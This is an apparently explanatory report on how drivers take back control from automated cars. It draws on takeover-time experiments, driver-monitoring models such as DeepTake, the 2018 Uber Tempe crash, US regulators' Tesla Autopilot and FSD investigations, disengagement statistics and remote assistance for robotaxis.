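Takeover times have a long tail, because most drivers respond within a few seconds and a minority take much longer. The older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, a common curve with a long right tail, the shares who would miss various deadlines are:

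| Time budget | Drivers with no input by the deadline |
|---|---|
| 4.33 s (the average) | 42% |
| 7 s | 8% |
| 10 s | 1.2% |

If an engineer set Li and colleagues' response time $T$ to the average for these drivers, about two in five of them would be late when the car requested a takeover at the last permitted moment. For 99% of them to respond in time, $T$ would have to be 10.3 seconds, slightly longer than the minimum wait in UN Regulation 157.

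The response time also depends on the budget. In the last row of the first table, four more seconds of budget made drivers 0.91 seconds slower, so each extra second left them with only 0.77 seconds more to spare. A model with a fixed $T$ would overestimate the benefit of the longer budget by about 30%. (In the same experiment, raising the budget from 11 to 15 seconds did not slow drivers any further.)

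Drivers vary widely in how quickly they brake, even in the same kind of emergency. In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2021), the car ahead braked as hard as it could at the moment of the transition demand. The 32 drivers took between 0 and 3.3 seconds to brake, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 46 metres in 3.3 seconds.

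Zhou and colleagues also tested a gentler handover, in which the automation and the driver each had half the control. Compared with a full handover, this raised the smallest time to collision by more than 0.2 seconds for 26 of the 32 drivers. But it also widened the differences between drivers in these emergencies, and several crashed while sharing control, which an average alone would not show.

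### Hands first, awareness later

A driver who has touched the controls may not yet know what is happening on the road. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2024), 30 Volvo employees took over in traffic on a public road in Gothenburg. The car appeared to drive itself, but someone in the back seat was driving it with a second steering wheel and pedals. Participants believed that this person was there to supervise the automation. Each participant had four stretches of "automated" driving, lasting four to six minutes, during which they could use a phone or read a magazine. After a takeover request, they had six seconds to press two buttons on the wheel.

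When driving manually, participants looked at the road ahead about 75% of the time. With the automation on, this fell to 41%, and one participant looked away for about five minutes. The takeover demand drew most participants' eyes to the instrument display, where a shrinking red bar showed the time left. One second after the demand, only 8% of glances were on the road ahead. Attention to the road returned to its normal level only after about 15 seconds.

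A different display might shorten this delay, and participants had little reason to hurry because nothing dangerous lay ahead. Still, Regulation 157 normally requires a car to wait only ten seconds before it begins to stop on its own. A driver who takes over just before then could be in control for about five seconds before looking at the road as much as usual. Looking at the road is also only a rough measure of awareness, since people can stare at a hazard without understanding it.

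*Driver Response to Take-Over Requests in Real Traffic* (2023), which appears to describe the same drives, breaks the response into steps. In 72% of cases, drivers looked at the instrument display before putting their hands on the wheel, putting a foot on the accelerator and switching off the automation. The order and timing varied, but all drivers had switched off the automation within ten seconds. Their responses were more closely related to where they were looking when the request came than to how many requests they had already experienced.

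A driver whose first input is fast can still crash. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, had 41 people each take over 32 times in a simulator built around a real car's cockpit. Participants were travelling at 100 km/h towards roadworks that blocked their lane, and had 4 to 10 seconds' notice to brake and move into the next lane, which contained other traffic. For a later test, Sun and colleagues sampled 200 collisions, which they said were 57.3% of the total, so about 350 of the 1,312 takeovers (more than a quarter) ended in a collision.

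In one crash, the driver had eight seconds' notice and braked after about one second, well under the average takeover time. The driver then moved into the next lane and collided with a car approaching from behind, 9.4 seconds after taking over. Judged only by the time to first input, this would have been an excellent response.

Stable control can take longer still. Pakdamanian and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers took 40 seconds to stabilise the vehicle.

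| What the driver has regained | Time after the transition demand |
|---|---|
| First deliberate input | 2.7 s on average, across many studies |
| Usual attention to the road ahead | About 15 s, on a public road |
| Stable control of the car | 40 s in one earlier study |

The right row depends on what the driver has to do next in the model. The first may be enough if the driver only has to brake in a straight line. But if the driver has to change lanes in traffic, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment, basing $T$ on the first row would make the modelled driver ready much too soon.

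### When the car gives no warning

In a silent failure, the automation stops working properly and the car doesn't alert the driver. Mole and colleagues studied such failures with 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds, one of whom they later excluded. Participants watched a simulated car steer itself round a bend at about 29 km/h. At some point in each 15-second trial the steering began to drift, and participants had to pull a paddle behind the wheel and steer back. Each completed 192 trials, half of them while listening for particular letters in a spoken sequence.

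The experimenters measured the severity of a failure by $F$, the number of seconds the car would take to leave the lane if nobody acted. When participants had no listening task, the time they had left at takeover was on average about

$$0.33 + 0.36F \text{ seconds},$$

and their response time was the rest of $F$.

| Time until the car would leave the lane ($F$) | Average response time | Average time left at takeover |
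|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.95 s | 1.05 s |
| 4 s | 2.23 s | 1.77 s |
| 6 s | 3.51 s | 2.49 s |

The same people took nearly four times as long to respond to the mildest of these failures as to the most severe. One explanation is that drivers act once enough visible error has built up, which takes longer when the drift is slow.

About 61% of the variation in the model's predictions came from differences between responses by the same driver, and 35% from differences between drivers. Mole and colleagues warn that these shares are approximate because the sample was small. If they are roughly right, even an exact measure of a driver's average response would leave most of the uncertainty, and predictions of that driver's next takeover would still often be wrong.

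The listening task reduced the average time left by only about 0.1 seconds. It also made responses more variable and steering corrections about 12% smaller at the same level of urgency. In Mole and colleagues' model with $F = 2$, these changes raised the predicted share of cars leaving the lane from 1.3% to 4.4%. An engineer who compared only the averages would probably have missed this increase in risk.

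The participants rarely left the lane, but they expected a failure in almost every trial, had their eyes on the road and met no traffic. Mole and colleagues therefore calculated that if drivers took one second longer to respond when a car stopped turning on a typical British bend, the car would leave its lane in more than 75% of failures. The increase is so steep because drivers have less than a second to spare. According to the fitted line, the average driver on a motorway bend, where $F$ is about 2.7 seconds, takes over with 1.3 seconds left and needs about half a second of that to correct the steering. That leaves about 0.8 seconds, which is shorter than the added delay.

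In a study with the testing company DEKRA, TU Dresden (2022) similarly found that people were only partly able to take over quickly and safely after technical malfunctions when the vehicle failed to prompt them. A very late alert is hardly better than none. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars that each drifted out of their lane on reaching the limits of their automation. One alerted the driver 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane and the other 0.47 seconds before.

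### Why people watch reliable automation badly

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch the automation and handle whatever it cannot. But even a motivated person cannot pay attention to a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Operators who seldom do the task also lose skill, yet they have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the task is harder than usual. Better automation makes this worse because it fails less often, which gives operators less practice.

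Car drivers are in a harder position than many plant operators, who may have minutes to diagnose a fault. In laboratory work that supports Bainbridge's argument, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Robert Molloy and their colleagues found that people missed more failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* builds on that work and reports changes in attention over simulated drives of only ten minutes, but notes that such changes might take longer to appear in a real car. It concludes that drivers who are required to stay attentive to partial automation appear increasingly inattentive.

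Alerts can return a driver's eyes to the road. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a test-track study of assisted driving, by Trent Victor and colleagues (2018), in which drivers who got no reminders looked away for up to 40 seconds at a time. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers hit an obstacle in their lane while looking at it. A camera that checked their gaze would have classed them as attentive, but they apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

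The timing of a demand also matters. Pipkorn and colleagues describe a simulator experiment that compared handing over every six minutes with handing over whenever the driver had looked away for ten seconds. Five seconds after the demand, drivers under the six-minute rule were looking at the road about 70% of the time, compared with 58% for drivers who had looked away. The drivers who had looked away caught up within 20 seconds. A driver-monitoring system that responds to inattention with an immediate handover therefore gives control to drivers when they are least prepared. Using the same signal to trigger an early reminder, while the car can still drive itself, would be safer.

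### Predicting a takeover before asking for it

DeepTake, the neural network that monitors drivers in the Safe-SCAD project, bases its predictions on the previous ten seconds of data from several sources:

| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Eye-tracking glasses | Gaze position, pupil size, length of fixations |
| Wearable sensor | Variation in heart rate, sweating |
| Questionnaire before the drive | Gender, stress, mental workload |
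| Current activity | Conversation, phone, reading or arithmetic |
| Car | Speed, lane position, distance to the hazard |

Pakdamanian and colleagues recruited 20 people aged 18 to 30 and analysed data from 17, who each went through 45 events in a simple simulator. Of every 15 events, six were genuine alarms, six were false alarms and three were hazards without an alarm. A warning came about 13 seconds before the hazard.

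| Prediction | Possible answers | DeepTake's accuracy | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Takes over or doesn't | 96% | 92% |
| Time | Under 2.6 s, 2.6 to 6.1 s, or over 6.1 s | 93% | 73% |
| Quality | Three classes, by how far the car moves sideways | 83% | 82% |

DeepTake's main advantage over the rival methods is therefore in predicting takeover time. But it predicts a broad class rather than a number of seconds, and its accuracy fell to 77% with five classes. The slowest class has no upper limit, so it includes both a driver who takes 7 seconds and one who takes 20, though only the first would take over within a ten-second budget.

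The 96% accuracy is also less informative than it looks, because accuracy depends on how common each answer is. If 95% of drivers responded to a demand, a program that always predicted a response would be right 95% of the time but would miss every driver who didn't respond. For safety, the important figure is the share of unresponsive drivers that the network identifies. Including false alarms makes the accuracy even harder to interpret, because a driver who ignores one may be asleep or may have checked the road and correctly decided to do nothing.

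Pakdamanian and colleagues acknowledge that the network might perform differently in other scenarios and that they had no data from real roads. Their instructions made participants responsible for the car's safety at all times and required them to stay attentive. That is closer to a Level 2 driver's duty than a Level 3 driver's, so the network was trained on data from people who had more reason to watch the road than its intended users would have.

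### Predicting the first seconds after a takeover

DeepTake makes its prediction before the handover, while Sun and colleagues model the driver's steering and braking just after it, so that the car can help if a crash looks likely. They start from bounded rationality, the idea that people pursue sensible goals with limited information, time and mental capacity.

Their simulated driver first learned, by trial and error in a motorway simulation, to make progress without crashing. They then gave it human limits. It misjudges distances, gives extra weight to objects that approach quickly, and acts up to two seconds after deciding to. The typical error in judging a distance $r$ is

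$$\sigma(r) = \min\left(\sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + (kr)^2},\; \sigma_{\max}\right),$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the error at close range, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest error allowed, and $k$ is set so that the error reaches this maximum at 150 metres. If $\sigma_0$ is 0.5 metres and $\sigma_{\max}$ is 3 metres, for example, the simulated driver misjudges a car 50 metres away by about 1.1 metres.

The limits change during a takeover, so the software keeps re-estimating them. It maintains 20 guesses about the driver's current limits, simulates the last half-second of driving with each one, and gives more weight to the guesses whose simulations best match what the driver did. This method is called a particle filter. The software then simulates the next three seconds and issues a warning if it predicts a collision.

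Sun and colleagues tested this on the 200 sampled collisions. The table shows the share of collisions that each method predicted at least a given time in advance.

| Method | 0.5 s | 1 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive model with human limits | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Simulated driver without human limits | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Every car keeps its speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

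In the crash described earlier, the adaptive model first predicted the collision 2.6 seconds before it happened, which could give the car time to brake or hold its lane.

However, the test included only takeovers that ended in a collision, so it did not measure false alarms. A program that always predicted a crash would have scored 100% in every column. Nearly three-quarters of the takeovers in the experiment ended without a collision, and the model's value depends largely on how often it would have interrupted those drivers.

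The evidence that the estimated limits correspond to something in the driver's mind is also weak. When the model inferred unusually poor distance perception, abnormal eye movements occurred at the same time in more than 75% of cases on average. But the analysis counted any overlap, however brief, as a match. It also treated the lowest 10% and highest 25% of values on a measure of scattered gaze as abnormal, so that measure alone was abnormal about 35% of the time. Many matches would occur by chance, and Sun and colleagues don't report how many.

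### A car that talks to its driver

DeepTake and the bounded-rationality model both treat the driver's behaviour as something to observe. In October 2026, Feng, who helped develop DeepTake, argued that this approach no longer works once a car talks to its driver, because talking changes the readiness being measured. A network could predict gaze equally well with and without prompting, but a prompted glance is weaker evidence that the driver understood the road.

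DeepTake's training data illustrate the problem. One of the four distracting activities was a conversation with the experimenter, so the network learned how people respond after chatting. A conversation in which the car asks the driver about the road might instead prepare the driver to take over, but the network has no data for distinguishing the two kinds of conversation.

If a car approaching roadworks asks the driver which lane is open, a correct answer is much stronger evidence of readiness than "I'm ready", but the exchange takes time and attention that the driver needs for the takeover. If it used four of the ten seconds available, the share of drivers who miss the deadline would rise from 1.2% to about 16%, based on the takeover times of the older drivers who had been reading, unless the question itself made them faster. Feng's rule is that a question is worthwhile only if the improvement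 in the driving decision outweighs the time and attention it takes, and the car must have a safe action available if the driver gives an ambiguous answer or none.

Feng also warns against using a car's memory of a driver in place of current evidence, because a driver who usually likes brisk driving may be exhausted today. Drivers also learn what they are responsible for from phrases such as "you can continue reading", so a language model that rewords such a phrase could change what they are allowed to do.

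This is an argument about how to interpret data, not an experimental result. Ordinary warnings also change drivers' attention, as Feng acknowledges, and refitting an existing model or adjusting its thresholds will sometimes be enough. Feng cites a test-track study in which talking with a conversational program changed how sleepy drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but the study did not establish whether they took over any better. If prompted and unprompted drivers with the same gaze drive equally well after a handover, the concern will matter much less in practice.

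### What simulators can and cannot establish

Sun and colleagues could produce about 350 collisions without hurting anyone only because they used a simulator. Simulators are also good for comparisons, since experimenters can repeat the same failure and change one thing at a time. They are less reliable for measuring absolute times. Pipkorn and colleagues report that drivers first looked at the road within about two seconds of a takeover demand in simulators, but within about three seconds on a test track.

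In other comparisons, people took over better in real cars than in simulators. The review cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, compared with 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis. But these were presumably test drivers who were already watching the road, so the difference may have little to do with the simulators. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues had 17 people take over before roadworks on a test track, and found that their driving deteriorated less after automation than in simulator studies. The track may have made people more careful, or the request to take over may have come early enough to limit the deterioration.

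The choice of volunteers also limits the results. Mole and colleagues, Pakdamanian and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues tested nobody older than 35, and most of the volunteers whose recruitment they describe came from universities. The longest of these experiments took about two hours, so none of them could test how people supervise a car after it has driven them for months without a mistake.

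## What happened when people supervised from the driver's seat

Outside the laboratory, people have supervised automated cars for months or years, some as paid safety drivers and many more as owners. The best records of how they supervised come from crashes, because investigators can then recover video, phone records and vehicle logs.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The vehicle was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving software, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The last column below uses states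 from the four-state handover model: A for automated driving, R for a pending request and H for human driving.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drives at about 70 km/h | Looks down towards her phone | A |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, classes her as a vehicle | Looking down | A |
| 5.2 | Classes her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down | A |
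| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down | A |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down | A |
| 1.5 | Classes her as unknown and partly in the lane, plans to steer round her | Looking down | A |
| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency | Looks up about 1 second before impact | A |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road | R |
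| 0.02 | Switches off because the driver has steered | Turns the wheel | H |

The software tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without detecting that she was crossing. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't predict where she was going. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

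When the software finally recognised an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, and it did not alert the driver. Uber designed it this way because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After that second, the car braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

The Volvo's factory-fitted collision system could have reacted sooner, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The simulated car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less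 than 16 km/h in the other three.

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, according to the NTSB. Hard braking had to begin at least about two seconds before impact to stop the car in time.

### The missing transition

This sequence lacks an early step from A to R, in which the car would have issued a transition demand while the driver still had time to respond. The car did enter R, but for only 0.18 seconds. The crash still satisfies both properties stated for the four-state model, because the car never withdrew its request and the request ended with the driver in control. Neither property requires a minimum time for the driver to respond.

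Another useful property would cover emergencies. Let $e$ hold when the software believes that a collision is imminent, and $K$ while the car is braking hard:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(e \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,(R \lor K)\big)$$

Under one formal rule, the software must be requesting a takeover or braking hard one tick after it recognises an emergency. If each tick is a tenth of a second, a model checker would have flagged Uber's design immediately, because the one-second suppression breaks this rule. But correcting the design would have gained only one second. Braking hard 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the car and might have given Herzberg time to get clear, but it could not have stopped the car before it reached her.

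To warn the driver earlier, the software would have had to respond to uncertainty in its own classifications. A warning triggered when an object ahead changed class for the second time would have sounded 4.2 seconds before impact, leaving her about two seconds to start braking. Earlier in the same drive, she had taken control three seconds after the system announced that it was disengaging. She might have reacted faster to a more urgent warning, but two seconds would still have been very little time. Such a rule might also produce constant false alarms in a city. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, so the company could have tested the rule on its recordings.

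### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The phone had been streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk.

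Uber had stopped using a second person in each car about five months earlier. A camera recorded every safety driver, but supervisors rarely watched the video. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings, although she had completed the route 73 times with the automation on. In the videos it did review between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 drivers who had broken its rule against using phones.

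Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone, and that Uber shared the blame because it had left her alone in the car. The case partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, since only the individual was convicted. But Vasquez could have prevented the crash, at least until about two seconds before it.

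Uber went back to two people per car and installed cameras that alert both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second suppression. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

### Attentive enough for Autopilot

Tesla owners who use Autopilot, a Level 2 system, supervise their cars without an employer watching. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers NHTSA's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA excluded 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on or was not relevant, or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people.

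For 109 of the frontal crashes, the regulator could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, drivers had at least five seconds to react, well above the average of 2.72 seconds that people needed to take over in experiments. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with suitable data, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. These drivers had passed Autopilot's own checks that they were engaged.

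The figures show that the checks missed some drivers who weren't ready, but they come only from crashes, so they don't show how many drivers saw similar hazards and braked in time. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier among makers of Level 2 systems because it combined weak checks on drivers with a system they could use very widely. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control.

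In another 111 crashes, drivers seem to have switched off Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, without realising it. They had turned the wheel hard enough to override it, but the cruise control stayed on. In the four-state model's terms, the steering was in H while the driver believed it was in A. The regulator analysed 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the override. Other manufacturers' systems paused lane-centring while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically, which prevents this mode confusion. This design also makes drivers more willing to steer, whereas Autopilot resisted their corrections and then switched its steering off.

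In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its models equipped with any version of Autopilot and conceded that the system's controls may be insufficient in some circumstances. In April 2024, NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation and opened another into whether the recall's software fix works, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*.

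### Full Self-Driving under investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also drives on city streets but is still a Level 2 system. In March 2026, NHTSA was conducting three investigations into it, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The investigation furthest along covers about 3.2 million vehicles and concerns glare, fog and dust that impair the car's cameras.

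The regulator upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that typically precedes a recall. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. FSD either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In each crash, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that an update to the detection software might have affected three of the crashes. Tesla may also have reported too few crashes because of gaps in its internal data.

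A letter to Tesla from NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, notes that the drivers may not have known that they had to intervene. It asks Tesla how much time passes between:

- the first appearance of the obstruction and the system's detection of it;
- detection and the alert to the driver;
- the alert and disengagement.

A formal model of this handover would need these numbers. The last is how long the driver has to take over if the system switches off. But the law already requires an FSD driver to be watching, so an alert only gives a second chance to a driver who has missed the fog or the glare.

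Another investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. It covers 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

Public records leave questions about more recent crashes unanswered. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports on two Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons they had stopped. A model that treats every stop as a safe state would miss this danger, whether the system or the driver stopped the car. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identify further deaths in federal filings that are also partly redacted.

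In another fatal crash, investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden FSD (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). That alone doesn't establish whether the override caused the crash or came too late to prevent it. A record showing only that a human was driving at impact wouldn't distinguish between the two.

Some Tesla owners have apparently stopped supervising altogether. Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, a Vietnamese account of an NBC News investigation, reports that NBC found dozens of videos of drivers who seemed to be asleep in moving Teslas. Some owners had defeated the cabin camera with a folded banknote. US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi objected to a message that some Teslas show when they detect drowsiness. It tells drivers to stay focused while using FSD, which a tired driver could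 read as advice to switch it on.

Tesla released version 15 of FSD to its first customers in November 2026. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the driver-monitoring camera now works more often with drivers who wear hats or sunglasses, but monitoring is less strict in the faster driving profiles.

### Cars that let the driver look away

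Privately owned Level 3 cars could show whether ordinary drivers take back control when asked, but the United States has had little experience with them. In spring 2026, Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* named Mercedes's Drive Pilot as the only system above Level 2 available to American consumers. It was authorised on only some roads in California and Nevada. It is unclear whether Mercedes still offers it on new cars at the end of 2026, since a system can remain authorised after it is no longer sold.

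Tesla does not yet let its customers look away from the road. Elon Musk said in April 2026 that they would "probably" get unsupervised FSD in the fourth quarter, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). In October, Tesla's head of AI software said the first customer cars could join its robotaxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027.

Even a perfect record in a small Level 3 fleet would prove little about crashes. If a fleet has no major collisions in $n$ miles, we can say with 95% confidence only that its collision rate is below about $3/n$. Tesla reports one major collision per two million miles for its cars driven manually with active safety features on. A Level 3 fleet would need about six million comparable miles without a major collision to show that it does at least as well.

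Records of transition demands would be useful much sooner. If a carmaker published how long each driver took to respond and how often the car had to stop by itself, engineers could replace laboratory takeover times with data from people who had owned the car for months.

### What a disengagement counts

The best-known public record of interventions comes from California. Under the rules in place before the state rewrote them in April 2026, companies testing autonomous cars there had to report each year how far the cars had driven and how often the self-driving system had disengaged. A disengagement counted if the software switched off because it had detected a failure, or if the test driver had to take immediate control for safety. Routine switch-offs, such as at the end of a test, did not count. The rules did not require reports on supervised systems in customers' cars, such as FSD.

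People often use miles per disengagement to rank companies, but a mile on an empty suburban road is much easier than one in central San Francisco. Companies also had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety, and could judge differently. A company that wants a good score has a reason to discourage its drivers from intervening early.

A simple count of disengagements can reveal little, because it gives each one the same weight. On the drive in Tempe, which was outside California's rules, Uber's automation disengaged after an alert 19 minutes before the crash, and again when the driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

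There is also a mathematical reason why the rate is weak evidence. Let $f$ be the number of dangerous software errors in a given distance and $c$ the share that the driver catches. If drivers never intervene needlessly, then

$$\text{disengagements} = fc, \qquad \text{uncaught errors} = f(1-c).$$

A low disengagement rate can therefore mean that the software makes few errors or that the driver misses many of them. Some invented numbers for 100,000 miles show the effect:

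| Dangerous errors | Share caught | Disengagements | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 95 | 5 |
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 20 | 75% | 15 | 5 |

From the first row to the second, the disengagement rate improves by more than a third, while uncaught errors rise eightfold. In the third row, the software is five times better than in the first, but the driver has become complacent, and just as many errors go uncaught.

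Crash data have the opposite gap. They include the uncaught errors that led to crashes, but hardly any of the successful interventions. If a Tesla driver brakes in time for a lorry that Autopilot has missed, the police don't file a report. Without a count of successful interventions, nobody can calculate $c$ or tell whether a low crash rate comes from good software or vigilant drivers. Engineers would have to record every intervention and simulate what the car would have done without it, as Volvo did for its own system after the Tempe crash. The simulation would also identify the needless interventions that the formula leaves out.

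### Testing the case for supervised driving

The argument for supervised automation is that the software and the driver make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. Monitoring the driver is meant to keep that second check working. Tesla's October 2026 safety report for North America supports this with the following figures, as given in *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*:

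| Who or what was driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 6,006,200 |
| Tesla driven manually, active safety features on | 2,031,221 |
| Average US driver | 660,164 |

FSD's advantage is about ninefold over the average driver but only threefold over manually driven Teslas, which is a fairer comparison because the cars are similar. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of FSD, because owners choose when to switch it on and may prefer easy roads or good weather. No independent auditor has checked the figures.

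Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active in the five seconds before impact. That covers most last-moment takeovers, but it can miss crashes that happen more than five seconds after a bad handover. In one simulator crash recorded by Sun and colleagues, the driver hit another car 9.4 seconds after taking over. A similar rule for Autopilot's steering would have missed about 12 of the 55 accidental overrides that NHTSA analysed in detail. NHTSA's July letter uses a 15-second window.

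Missing reports could also distort the comparison. In 2024, NHTSA found that Tesla largely received data only on crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and that airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police. If one side of a comparison counted only airbag crashes and the other counted all police-reported ones, the crash rates of two equally safe cars would appear to differ more than fivefold. Tesla's figures are therefore meaningful only if "major collision" means the same thing in every row.

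Tesla also claims that version 15 improves the rate of critical interventions by a factor of 25, but it has not defined a critical intervention or said what it compared the new version with. Interventions could fall because the system makes fewer errors or because drivers pay less attention, and this version relaxes monitoring for some drivers. Collision data can't yet show which explanation is right. If FSD went from one major collision per six million miles to one per 150 million, Tesla would need billions of miles to measure the new rate precisely.

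A randomised trial would be a much better test. Tesla could offer FSD to a random half of a group of willing owners and count every major collision in both halves, whether or not FSD was on. This would remove the effect of owners' choices about when to use the system, and it wouldn't need a five-second rule. Suppose each half has 25,000 cars that each drive 12,000 miles in a year, and those with FSD use it for half their miles. If Tesla's figures are right and apply equally to all roads, the expected totals are about 148 collisions without FSD and 99 with it, a large enough difference to detect fairly reliably. A second trial could give all the cars FSD and assign stricter driver monitoring at random, which would show whether stricter monitoring prevents crashes.

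## Remote staff who help driverless fleets

Driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel to notice their mistakes. The staff who help them work in an operations centre, share thousands of cars between them and normally look at a car only when it sends a request for help. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. All seven described their procedures, but none disclosed how often staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the staff who help Aurora's driverless lorries to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers.

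### What happens when a car asks for help

Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, uses remote assistance, in which staff advise and the car does the driving. Waymo's letter to Markey and an earlier explanation by Waymo (2024) describe these steps:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as traffic cones in an unusual pattern, and sends a question. It may ask even when it could confidently go on, as an extra check.
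2. Software passes the question to a free member of staff who is certified to answer that type of question.
3. The assistant looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and can rewind the video.
4. The assistant answers the question or suggests a path.
5. The car compares the advice with what its sensors now detect, and follows it, delays it or rejects it.
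6. The assistant returns to the pool and waits for a question from another car.

Remote assistants take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer a car's question. The car keeps control in the meantime and usually resolves the question before anyone replies. In one of Waymo's videos, an assistant suggests a route, but the car waits because it has detected a cyclist about to cross that route.

The four-state handover model has no state for a car that keeps driving while it waits for remote staff to answer a question. The car can safely withdraw such a question without notice, unlike a takeover request, because nobody else is about to drive. A model of a robotaxi therefore needs a separate state for this situation, from which the car can return directly to automated driving.

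Companies also differ in what the vehicle does while it waits. Motional's cars typically stop or slow to a crawl before they request help, and send a proposed plan for the remote assistant to approve. If remote help doesn't solve the problem, Motional may send someone to the car. Aurora's lorries pull off the motorway if nobody answers.

### Waymo advises, Tesla can drive

Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025. Its letter to Markey describes a help queue much like Waymo's, but Tesla's staff can do more to the car.

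| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Usual help | Answers and suggested paths | Advice, new paths or destinations, short nudges forwards or backwards, system reboots |
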